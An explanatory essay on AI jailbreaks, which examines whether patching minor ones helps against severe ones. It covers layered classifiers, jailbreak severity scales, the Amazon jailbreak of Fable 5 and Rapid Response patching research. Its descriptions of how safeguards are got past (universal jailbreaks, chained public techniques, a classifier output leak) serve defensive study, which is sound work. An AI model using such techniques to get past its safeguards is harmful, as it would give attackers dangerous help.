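# Whether patching minor AI jailbreaks protects against later severe exploits

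## What a jailbreak is and what it means to patch one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards against giving dangerous help. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for things like a nerve agent recipe or a working cyberattack, and add further checks around the model. Users still keep finding jailbreaks. Most are minor, because the behaviour they unlock poses little or no danger or is already available from other tools, but a few are severe. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it by changing the model or its safeguards.

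Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that gets a model to do something harmless that its safeguards should have blocked. The developer blocks the prompt. A year later, someone else looks for a jailbreak that gives real help with an attack on a power grid. Does the earlier fix make that person less likely to find one?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, and had it point out software flaws that weaker models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more innocent coding requests than the previous classifier did. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and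 someone looking for a jailbreak next year will probably try a different one.

Jailbreaks differ in scope as well as danger. A narrow jailbreak works for a single request or a few similar ones, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an early example of a universal jailbreak. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, adding a single block of text got ChatGPT to answer restricted questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content. Developers are now drafting severity scales that score scope and danger separately, because a universal jailbreak of a weak model may yield nothing that a search engine wouldn't, while a narrow one may yield a single very dangerous answer.

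### The layers of safeguards

Refusal training is the layer of defense inside the model. The developer trains the model on examples of dangerous requests until it declines them and similar requests on its own. Early models were trivial to jailbreak, according to CNAS, and developers then added classifiers, so a harmful request had to get past several systems instead of one.

An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has rearranged these parts. Anthropic's older system judged the prompt and answer separately, and testers found attacks that got through because of that separation. The replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the answer together with the prompt. Running an accurate classifier on all traffic takes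 a lot of compute, so the newer design has two stages. The first check reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious (about a tenth of traffic in one version) to a second check, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Only the second check can refuse. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activations. The model already computes those activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no compute.

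The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges on live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. For ordinary users, that means 500 interruptions per million exchanges instead of 3,800.

Other safeguards detect misuse and respond to it. Automated monitors can check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and offline monitoring searches past conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. When either detects an attacker, the developer can close the account. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it concedes has real downsides with customers. Developers can also use access controls to limit the riskiest capabilities to customers they have vetted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6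 Astra as the company's first model to reach the top level of its scale for cyber capability. OpenAI lists a similar set of safeguards for the model: training to refuse harmful cyber requests, added protections against misuse, monitoring that can stop activity, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out the arithmetic behind the case for stacking layers. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. ARI notes that independence is an assumption, and it is a generous one. The same company builds all five layers, often from similar training examples, so a request strange enough to fool one layer is more likely than average to fool the next. If one attack in a hundred passes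 all five for some shared reason, the true figure is at least 1%, a thousand times higher than the calculation gives. Attackers also search for attacks that work instead of choosing them at random.

Layered defenses make patching easier. A successful attack has to get past every layer that can block it, so the developer can stop it by fixing whichever one is quickest to change. Retraining a classifier is usually a smaller job than retraining the model it guards.

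### What an attack success rate measures

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers when the jailbreak is used. Suppose a tester writes 200 harmful requests. The model answers 2 of them (1%) without the jailbreak and 120 (60%) with it. After the developer patches the model, the tester sends the same 200 requests with the same jailbreak, and the model answers 6 (3%).

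How serious a jailbreak appears depends on how its answers are graded. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. They called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions (75%). A more lenient grading standard would have produced more successes from the same transcripts.

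A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. The researchers find it only partly reassuring that attackers end up with a weaker model, because the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can find others that lower performance even less.

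The larger limitation, for the question of next year's attack, is that an attack success rate belongs to a particular jailbreak. A patch can push a known jailbreak from 60% to 3% and leave the next one exactly as easy to find as before. To see whether finding has become harder, one has to measure the search. Cunningham and colleagues did this too:

| | Older system | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
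| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 |
| Finds per thousand queries | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Hours needed to find one of those | 27 on average | 100 |

This figure rests on only two finds and on hours the testers reported themselves, but it is still the right kind of measure because it tracks how much effort the next attacker will need. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in more than 1,700 hours of work. Results from an intermediate version are a reason to be cautious about that finding. Participants in the bounty programme, which paid outsiders for finds, had not produced a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

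### No faulty line to correct

Patching has a clear meaning for ordinary software. In SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, an intruder types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way. He discusses prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking in which a document that the model reads contains hidden instructions. A database keeps commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so there is no separation for programmers to enforce. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

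That argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and no document needs to be disguised as something else. He also argues that a filter that blocks known bad phrases fails because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and this applies to jailbreaks too.

A jailbreak exploits an error in a learned boundary rather than a faulty line of code. ARI explains this with a program that tells cats from dogs. The program plots each animal by how pointed its ears are and how slit its pupils are, and training draws a line between the two groups. The program then classifies each new animal by which side of the line it falls on. Refusal works in a similar way, with vastly more dimensions and with "answer" and "refuse" as the two sides. The line is estimated from examples, so it will be wrong in places where examples were scarce, and a jailbreak is a prompt that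 lands in one of those places. To patch the jailbreak, the developer typically adds examples similar to it and trains the model again, which shifts the line there. The line may also shift elsewhere, and nobody can inspect all of it or test every possible prompt to see where.

A shift that blocks more harmful requests tends to block more harmless ones too. Developers deliberately accept some of this overblocking. Anthropic, for example, sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this band counts as minor, because the developer would have been fairly content to allow them.

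Security specialists recognised that AI models are hard to patch before chatbots were common. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report on a July 2022 workshop that compared weaknesses in AI systems with ordinary software flaws. They write that patching a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be feasible at all. A remedy for one version may not work on another, and people often can't agree on whether a given behaviour is a flaw. An earlier paper, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw less harmful but leaves it in place. By that standard, nearly every jailbreak patch is a mitigation. Musser and colleagues expected this, and they also expected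 developers to keep systems with known weaknesses online.

Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks on AI systems such as jailbreaks, has said that his field wrote "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere." Google excludes jailbreaks from the programme that pays outsiders for reporting AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and has argued that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both work in AI safety research, disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that a developer who hears of a jailbreak can usually fix it. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since stopping one reported jailbreak is often quick but nobody has managed to stop jailbreaks in general. The remaining disagreement is over how many unreported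 jailbreaks a patch stops along with the reported one.

### How a minor patch could help later, and how it could fail

Few people argue for ignoring minor jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a rating system that gives jailbreaks a zero for capability gain if they take an attacker no further than existing tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum stresses that developers should still deal with such flaws through their standard procedures. Dealing with them could also protect against severe jailbreaks in three ways, but it is uncertain whether it does.

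The patch may also block related attacks. Moving the boundary between allowed and blocked prompts in one spot usually moves it nearby, so a dangerous prompt that resembles the harmless one may stop working before anybody has tried it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that, with some methods, a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Developers can test for this wider protection with out-of-distribution attacks, which are unlike the examples used to make the patch.

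A severe attack may need several components, each unimpressive alone. Research by one of those two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, all combinations of simple techniques that were already public. Patching one technique breaks every combination that depends on it, unless the attacker has a substitute. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak can get a higher rating if it combines with other unpatched findings into something materially worse.

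Every report of a minor jailbreak gives the developer's staff practice at reproducing and judging a jailbreak, building a patch and checking that the patch works. They may do all of this faster when a dangerous report arrives. They may also get better at noticing attacks that nobody reports. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to hone an attack, and the failed attempts leave traces if the developer keeps logs. Better practice would shorten the time for which severe jailbreaks work, though it wouldn't make them rarer.

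The same patch can also do nothing for the future, or make it worse.

A patch may overfit and block only the reported example. It then scores very well when the developer reruns that example, but an attacker who changes the wording still gets through. Until somebody tests the patch on new attacks, it looks identical to one that blocks a wide range of them.

People who attack ordinary software sometimes build their tools from a public report of a flaw, or from the patch, which shows where the flaw was. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that if someone posts a powerful one on social media, bad actors can use it until the developer patches it. A minor jailbreak reveals little that is dangerous in itself, but it may show people which kinds of attack the model is vulnerable to.

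Patching minor jailbreaks can create false assurance. "Blocked in over 99% of cases" describes a single technique, but it is easy to mistake for a statement about the whole model. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer sellers who understand how theirs reduces the risk. A developer can mislead itself in the same way. A long list of closed reports looks like progress, but if every report was minor, the list may never have included the weakness that a severe exploit would use. The harm comes when somebody acts on that impression, for instance by releasing a more capable model behind safeguards that have been tested only against minor problems.

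## How jailbreaks are graded from minor to severe

The number of jailbreak reports a developer has closed means little unless the jailbreaks are graded by severity, and in mid-2026 AI developers had no agreed way to grade them. Anthropic complained of this on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5. It had taken the model offline under a US government order that followed the Amazon jailbreak. In the announcement, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three kinds: minor, narrow harmful and universal. Within days it added a draft scale with five levels.

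### The safety margin

Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak depends on its safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. The classifiers allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so most of their errors are blocks on harmless requests, which annoy users but give attackers little. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate people.

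In the follow-up post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission. A criminal would send much the same requests as a professional, and nothing in the text proves that the client agreed, so for now Anthropic blocks them all. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, tend to help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction, and those blocked requests make up much of the safety margin. Benign uses, such as debugging, are the last category, which the classifiers should allow but sometimes block.

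Anthropic puts looking for software flaws in its high-risk category if other widely available models would struggle to find the flaws, and in its low-risk category if those models could find them too. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic also changes the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company's updated biology classifiers block many fewer harmless requests than they did at launch. People no longer need a jailbreak to get answers to the requests that are no longer blocked.

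### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or, sometimes, the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches one specific behaviour that Anthropic does mean to block. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them. Universal jailbreaks concern the company most. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June, it reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

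The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal is partly a matter of choice. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, requires that a jailbreak get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A jailbreak that worked on 70% of them would fall below that threshold but still be very useful to an attacker.

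These three labels also leave out how much skill a jailbreak takes and how many people know about it. A universal jailbreak that one expert found and reported privately gets the same label as one that anybody can copy from a forum.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale adds those missing factors. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a CJS-4 is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1, so a developer who closed two dozen CJS-1 reports would still have removed less total severity than one who closed a single CJS-4.

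A jailbreak's severity level comes from its scores on four axes. The first, capability gain, measures how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak whose output matches an expert's work, or significantly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker then needs the expertise that the jailbreak was supposed to supply. For example, if an attacker receives fifty supposed software flaws and only three are real, they need expertise to pick out the three.

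Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic counts breadth because a broad technique lets an attacker repeat the attack at scale and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a jailbreak technique they already know into a working attack. A jailbreak scores low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak could produce expert-level exploits but still require a prompting specialist to use it.

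Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The score is highest for a public technique and 0 for one that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate score for techniques that standard red-teaming (testing by people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) would find. The score can rise suddenly if whoever found the jailbreak posts it online.

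The total of the four scores sets the provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is. Mitchell's examples from the two ends of the scale are a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

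A grader may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests reasons for raising it. A single output may be alarming by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may exploit a fundamental ability of the model, so that a patch will take a long time. It may also link with other open findings.

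Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak with a capability gain of only 1 can still get a much higher rating if it is also broad, easy to use and public. The Frontier Model Forum's framework, published in November 2026, uses nearly the same axes but seems designed to prevent this. It scores each axis from 0 to 3 and, according to Tom's Hardware, makes capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a small gain should keep the rating low. The Forum also defines some scores more concretely. A jailbreak gets the top score on scope only if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. The lowest score for ease of discovery goes to techniques that require privileged access, special infrastructure or a lot of money to find.

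Tom's Hardware called the two documents "strikingly similar" but had no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the second. The Forum has not finalized its version either. It invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on the ratings before then.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging tool Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's grade can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, Anthropic would grade the jailbreak as a major gain for an attacker, assuming no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same result would provide no capability gain today and be graded CJS-0.

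The Forum applies a similar rule to attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Tom's Hardware explains that a jailbreak that gets a model to do this gives an attacker little advantage, because black-market services already sell such attacks. The rating rises only if the model's attack is better than those for sale.

There are strong practical reasons for a moving baseline. A developer can only deny attackers what they couldn't get elsewhere, and time staff spend on a jailbreak that yields tutorial material is time away from one that yields more. But the resulting grade is a poor measure of harm. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital does the same damage whether or not another model would have helped.

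People can also disagree about where the baseline lies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's autumn 2026 tests comparing GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with Claude Mythos, the model family Fable 5 comes from. In a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser, Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) and GLM-5.3 in 50 (12.2%), a difference that could be due to chance. On a second test, Mythos succeeded 6% of the time and GLM-5.3 4%. Two other popular downloadable models scored 0%.

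Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, such as GLM-5.3. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked this standard of exploit writing might therefore have given attackers a large gain in June and almost none by autumn. That depends on whether GLM-5.3 counts as "widely available", because many attackers lack the enormous computing power needed to run it at a workable speed.

The industry knew of this difficulty before anyone drafted a jailbreak scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists baselining as an open question that might benefit from shared practices across companies. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

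### The CNAS axes

CNAS designed its own four axes for the US government to use and published them on 26 June 2026, a few days before Anthropic's announcement. They partly overlap with the CJS axes.

| What the axis measures | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth (cybersecurity only) | Universality (all domains) |
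| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people could get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How long a task it survives | No separate axis | Depth |

The clearest gap in the CJS scale is depth, or how long an interaction a jailbreak works for. It may work for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a task in which the model acts by itself over many steps. An attacker might get a piece of code from a single exchange, but in a long task the model might carry out much of the attack. A jailbreak's depth can also increase quickly. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days.

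CNAS also counts danger across domains, while the CJS scale covers only cybersecurity. A jailbreak that unlocks both hacking and biological weapons work therefore gets no extra CJS points for the biology. Anthropic gives any public technique full marks for discoverability, but CNAS distinguishes between a technique that somebody has described openly and a finished prompt that anyone can paste in.

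The CJS scale handles effort better. CNAS partly covers effort under diffusion, since fewer people can reproduce a difficult jailbreak, but a technique can be public and still take days of skilled work for each attack. CNAS also gives no method for combining its axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about which of two jailbreaks is worse. It does link the assessment to a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak, through wider safeguard changes and user identity checks, to cutting off public access.

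Other grading schemes count factors that both scales leave out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an organisation that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 partly by how many models and vendors they affect, which matters because one company's patch doesn't protect another company's model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that Anthropic's criteria ignore what the jailbroken model can reach. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot may be an emergency in a model that controls a company's live systems. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. Such a grade reflects harm more accurately but arrives late, because a developer deciding what to patch this week usually doesn't know where all its customers have connected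 the model.

Resilient Cyber bases its warning on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and was the model for Anthropic's proposal. CVSS gave the industry a common way to describe severity, but its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

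### How a minor jailbreak can become severe

The grade falls in the Log4Shell example, but grades can also rise. Increases matter more to anyone deciding whether to patch a minor jailbreak.

A jailbreak technique may become dangerous because the model it targets has improved. Suppose someone gets past a classifier in 2026 and obtains a list of security flaws that free scanners also find. The jailbreak is graded CJS-0, and the developer doesn't patch it. A year later, the developer releases a model that can find flaws no other tool can, behind a classifier trained on much the same examples. If the same technique still works, it could now get the top score for capability gain. But it may well fail, since both the model and the classifier have changed.

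A minor jailbreak can be close to a severe one even without a new model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the same abilities. A jailbreak that gets slightly past them allows routine work, while one that gets further unlocks abilities that Anthropic gives only to vetted partners.

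Minor jailbreaks can also be combined. One might get a model to point out flaws that other tools could find, and another might get it to write a crude exploit for a textbook flaw. Each would score low, but together they could help an attacker go from an unexamined program to a working attack. The CJS scale allows a higher grade for such a combination if the grader knows about both jailbreaks. Graders are least likely to know this about jailbreaks rated CJS-0, because scoring stops before anyone assesses their breadth or ease of use. Anthropic doesn't say whether the rule for linked jailbreaks can raise one above CJS-0.

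A grade therefore applies to a technique used on a particular model at a particular date. A technique that is a minor jailbreak today may be a severe one on next year's model, and patching it now helps directly if the patch carries over to that model. Changing baselines also make it hard to judge progress by counting jailbreaks. If reports of severe jailbreaks halve in a year, safeguards may have improved, or other tools may now offer similar help, so that the same jailbreaks score lower.

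### Who assigns the grade

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a financial interest in the result. While the government order kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic called the Amazon finding only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and CNAS noted that the finding's severity remained contested. Anthropic classed it as minor on 30 June, when it announced that the government had lifted the order. The moving baseline adds to this conflict of interest, because evidence that a competitor's model is dangerous lowers the grade of a jailbreak of the developer's own model.

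The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, as some do, and would prefer an independent body to run the scale. It favours OWASP, a security organisation that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and admits to the bias. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, describes the proposal as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. Techzine still agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admits it knows very little about the specifics.

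In its defense, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has asked governments, academics and civil society for criticism. The floor rule also prevents a grader from lowering a score at the end, but whoever assigns the four scores can still give the zero that ends the scoring.

Outsiders can check capability gain. In the Amazon case, Anthropic named the weaker models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, so anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the test. But a successful repeat only shows that those particular answers gave an attacker nothing new. The same technique might have produced more useful answers if someone had developed it further.

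CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models, reproduce each reported jailbreak along with its variants and try them on models from across the industry. This would help with grading, but testing variants takes far more work than rerunning one prompt, and most reports concern minor jailbreaks. Agencies with limited staff would have to choose which reports to test fully before they had reliable grades to guide them.

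## How a reported jailbreak becomes a patch, and how far the patch reaches

A developer can only patch a jailbreak it knows about. Anthropic pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of others, and keeps "a range of rapid response options with different tradeoffs". It also wants its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* to be the central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. The programme mainly seeks universal jailbreaks, so people who find a minor one have little financial reason to report it, and the developer may have to find it in its own logs.

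### The steps of a patch

Staff first reproduce the jailbreak to check that it works and to find out which layer let it through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report, received during a test of Anthropic's classifiers, that looked like a universal jailbreak. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had correctly flagged the harmful answers. A programming error, which is an unusual cause of a jailbreak, had let up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments that models write in) reach the user after the flag.

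If the classifier did miss the attack, the developer needs training examples, and one report supplies only one. A language model can write the rest by summarising the trick in the reported prompt and writing new prompts that use it to ask for other harmful things. This step is important for minor jailbreaks because the reported prompt may ask for something harmless, while the variants can ask for chemical weapons. The developer can then train the classifier on requests where the trick would be dangerous.

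The developer then retrains a classifier, or sometimes the model itself, on the variants mixed with harmless prompts. Without the harmless prompts, the classifier might learn to block anything that looks odd.

Next the developer counts how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. One low-risk method is a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on real traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way throughout December 2025.

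If the count is tolerable, the developer deploys the patch, watches for attacks that get past it, and repeats the process for each new gap. Anthropic suggests monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a gap.

### Rapid Response: patching from one example

By late 2024, attackers had publicly broken several promising defenses within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers get good at spotting new jailbreaks and blocking each one quickly, rather than rely on a defense nobody can break.

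The researchers built a benchmark to test whether this could work. It uses six published attack strategies, each representing one determined attacker. They ran all six on 100 harmful requests to make training examples and on another 100 to make test attacks of the same kind. For a third 100, they used altered versions of the strategies to make test attacks. They defended GPT-4o and two small open models, each with an input classifier called Llama Guard 2 in front of it. To measure wrongly blocked requests, they used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

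Peng and colleagues showed the defender a few successful attacks for each strategy, and only one in the hardest condition. They then prompted a language model to write 1,000 variants per strategy and compared five ways of turning this material into a patch.

| Method | What it does | How it held up on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on the attacks, variants and harmless prompts | Best of the five |
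| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns, then blocks any prompt that matches one | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Embedding | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on those | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks whenever it judges a prompt | Lost less than regex or embedding |
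| Defense prompt | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

With one example of each attack strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and 93.6% on the altered ones. The retraining took only a single pass over 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless.

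Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the one example, the attack success rate after guard fine-tuning averaged 12% across both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. The rate was about 40% lower with the strongest writer than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily in between. Many of the variants weren't faithful copies of the original attack. A developer with one report and a mediocre variant writer can apparently still make a decent patch by generating many variants.

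After a single example of each attack strategy, the regex patterns cut the success rate more than 15-fold for attacks that closely resembled the example. They did much worse on altered attacks, as one would expect from a patch that overfits.

Peng and colleagues call their altered attacks "out-of-distribution", but each was an unseen variant of one of six strategies, and the defender had already seen an example of every strategy. The 15-fold figure therefore estimates how well a patch holds when attackers modify a known jailbreak, not how well it holds against a jailbreak built on a different idea.

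The benchmark also leaves out adaptive attackers. The researchers designed the altered versions themselves and didn't ask anybody to look for a way around the patched classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to tailor attacks to it, and leave that question to further research.

### What the two ratios leave behind

If a jailbreak works on 60% of attempts before the patch, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts succeeds 6,000 times. After the patch, the same number of attempts would succeed 25 times if the success rate fell by a factor of 240, and 400 times if it fell by a factor of 15.

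| | Before the patch | Same kind of attack, after | Altered attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 10,000 attempts | 6,000 | 25 | 400 |
| Average attempts per success | 1.7 | 400 | 25 |

An attacker who reuses the old jailbreak now needs about 400 attempts for one success, which most people won't bother with, but altering it reduces that to about 25. If each attempt were an independent draw, 75 attempts with the altered version would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and software can send 75 prompts in a few minutes. But an account that sends 75 forbidden requests in a row is easy to notice, so the patch makes the attacker easier to catch if somebody is monitoring.

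A low average success rate can also include one strategy that still works much more often. If the patch blocked five strategies completely and the sixth still worked 24% of the time, the average would also be 4%. An attacker who tried all six would soon settle on the sixth, and the patch would hinder that attacker much less than the average suggests.

Whether 400 remaining successful attacks are acceptable depends on how much harm one can do. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to patch before much harm accumulates. They think it may not be enough by itself when a single answer could cause great harm.

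They also ask whether people tend to jailbreak a model for something trivial, such as repeating a swear word, before anyone uses the same jailbreak for something dangerous. If they do, reports of minor jailbreaks are early warnings, and a quick patch can remove a technique before anyone misuses it. The approach depends on someone who is well-intentioned, or careless enough to get caught, using the technique early. An attacker who develops a new technique privately and uses it once gives the developer no example to train on until the harm is done.

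Developers took up rapid response quickly. Within a few months, Sharma and colleagues recommended it as a complement to their classifiers. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then announced stricter safeguards, first used for Claude Opus 4 and intended to make models harder to steal or use for catastrophic harm. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), production systems, including those safeguards, now use the Rapid Response framework. Anthropic also reports, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, that the US and British government bodies that test AI models have helped it check its assumptions about rapid response. The classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5 is a patch of broadly this kind. The exact ratios, though, come from 2024 models protected by a small open classifier, and there is no particular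 reason to expect the same ratios from a modern system.

### Attacks of a kind the patch has never seen

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates rapid response, gives an influential explanation for why patches leave gaps. It argues that safety training fails in two ways. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions against its training to be safe. In the second, mismatched generalisation, safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can understand and answer some requests it hasn't learned to refuse.

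A patch made from examples extends the safety training a little further into that uncovered range. But a more capable model can understand more kinds of request, so the range grows with each generation. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger wouldn't solve the problem alone, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic ran into mismatched generalisation when they tried to patch the model itself. In preliminary experiments, they trained a model on attacks that had succeeded against it, but what it learned didn't reliably transfer between settings, for instance from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

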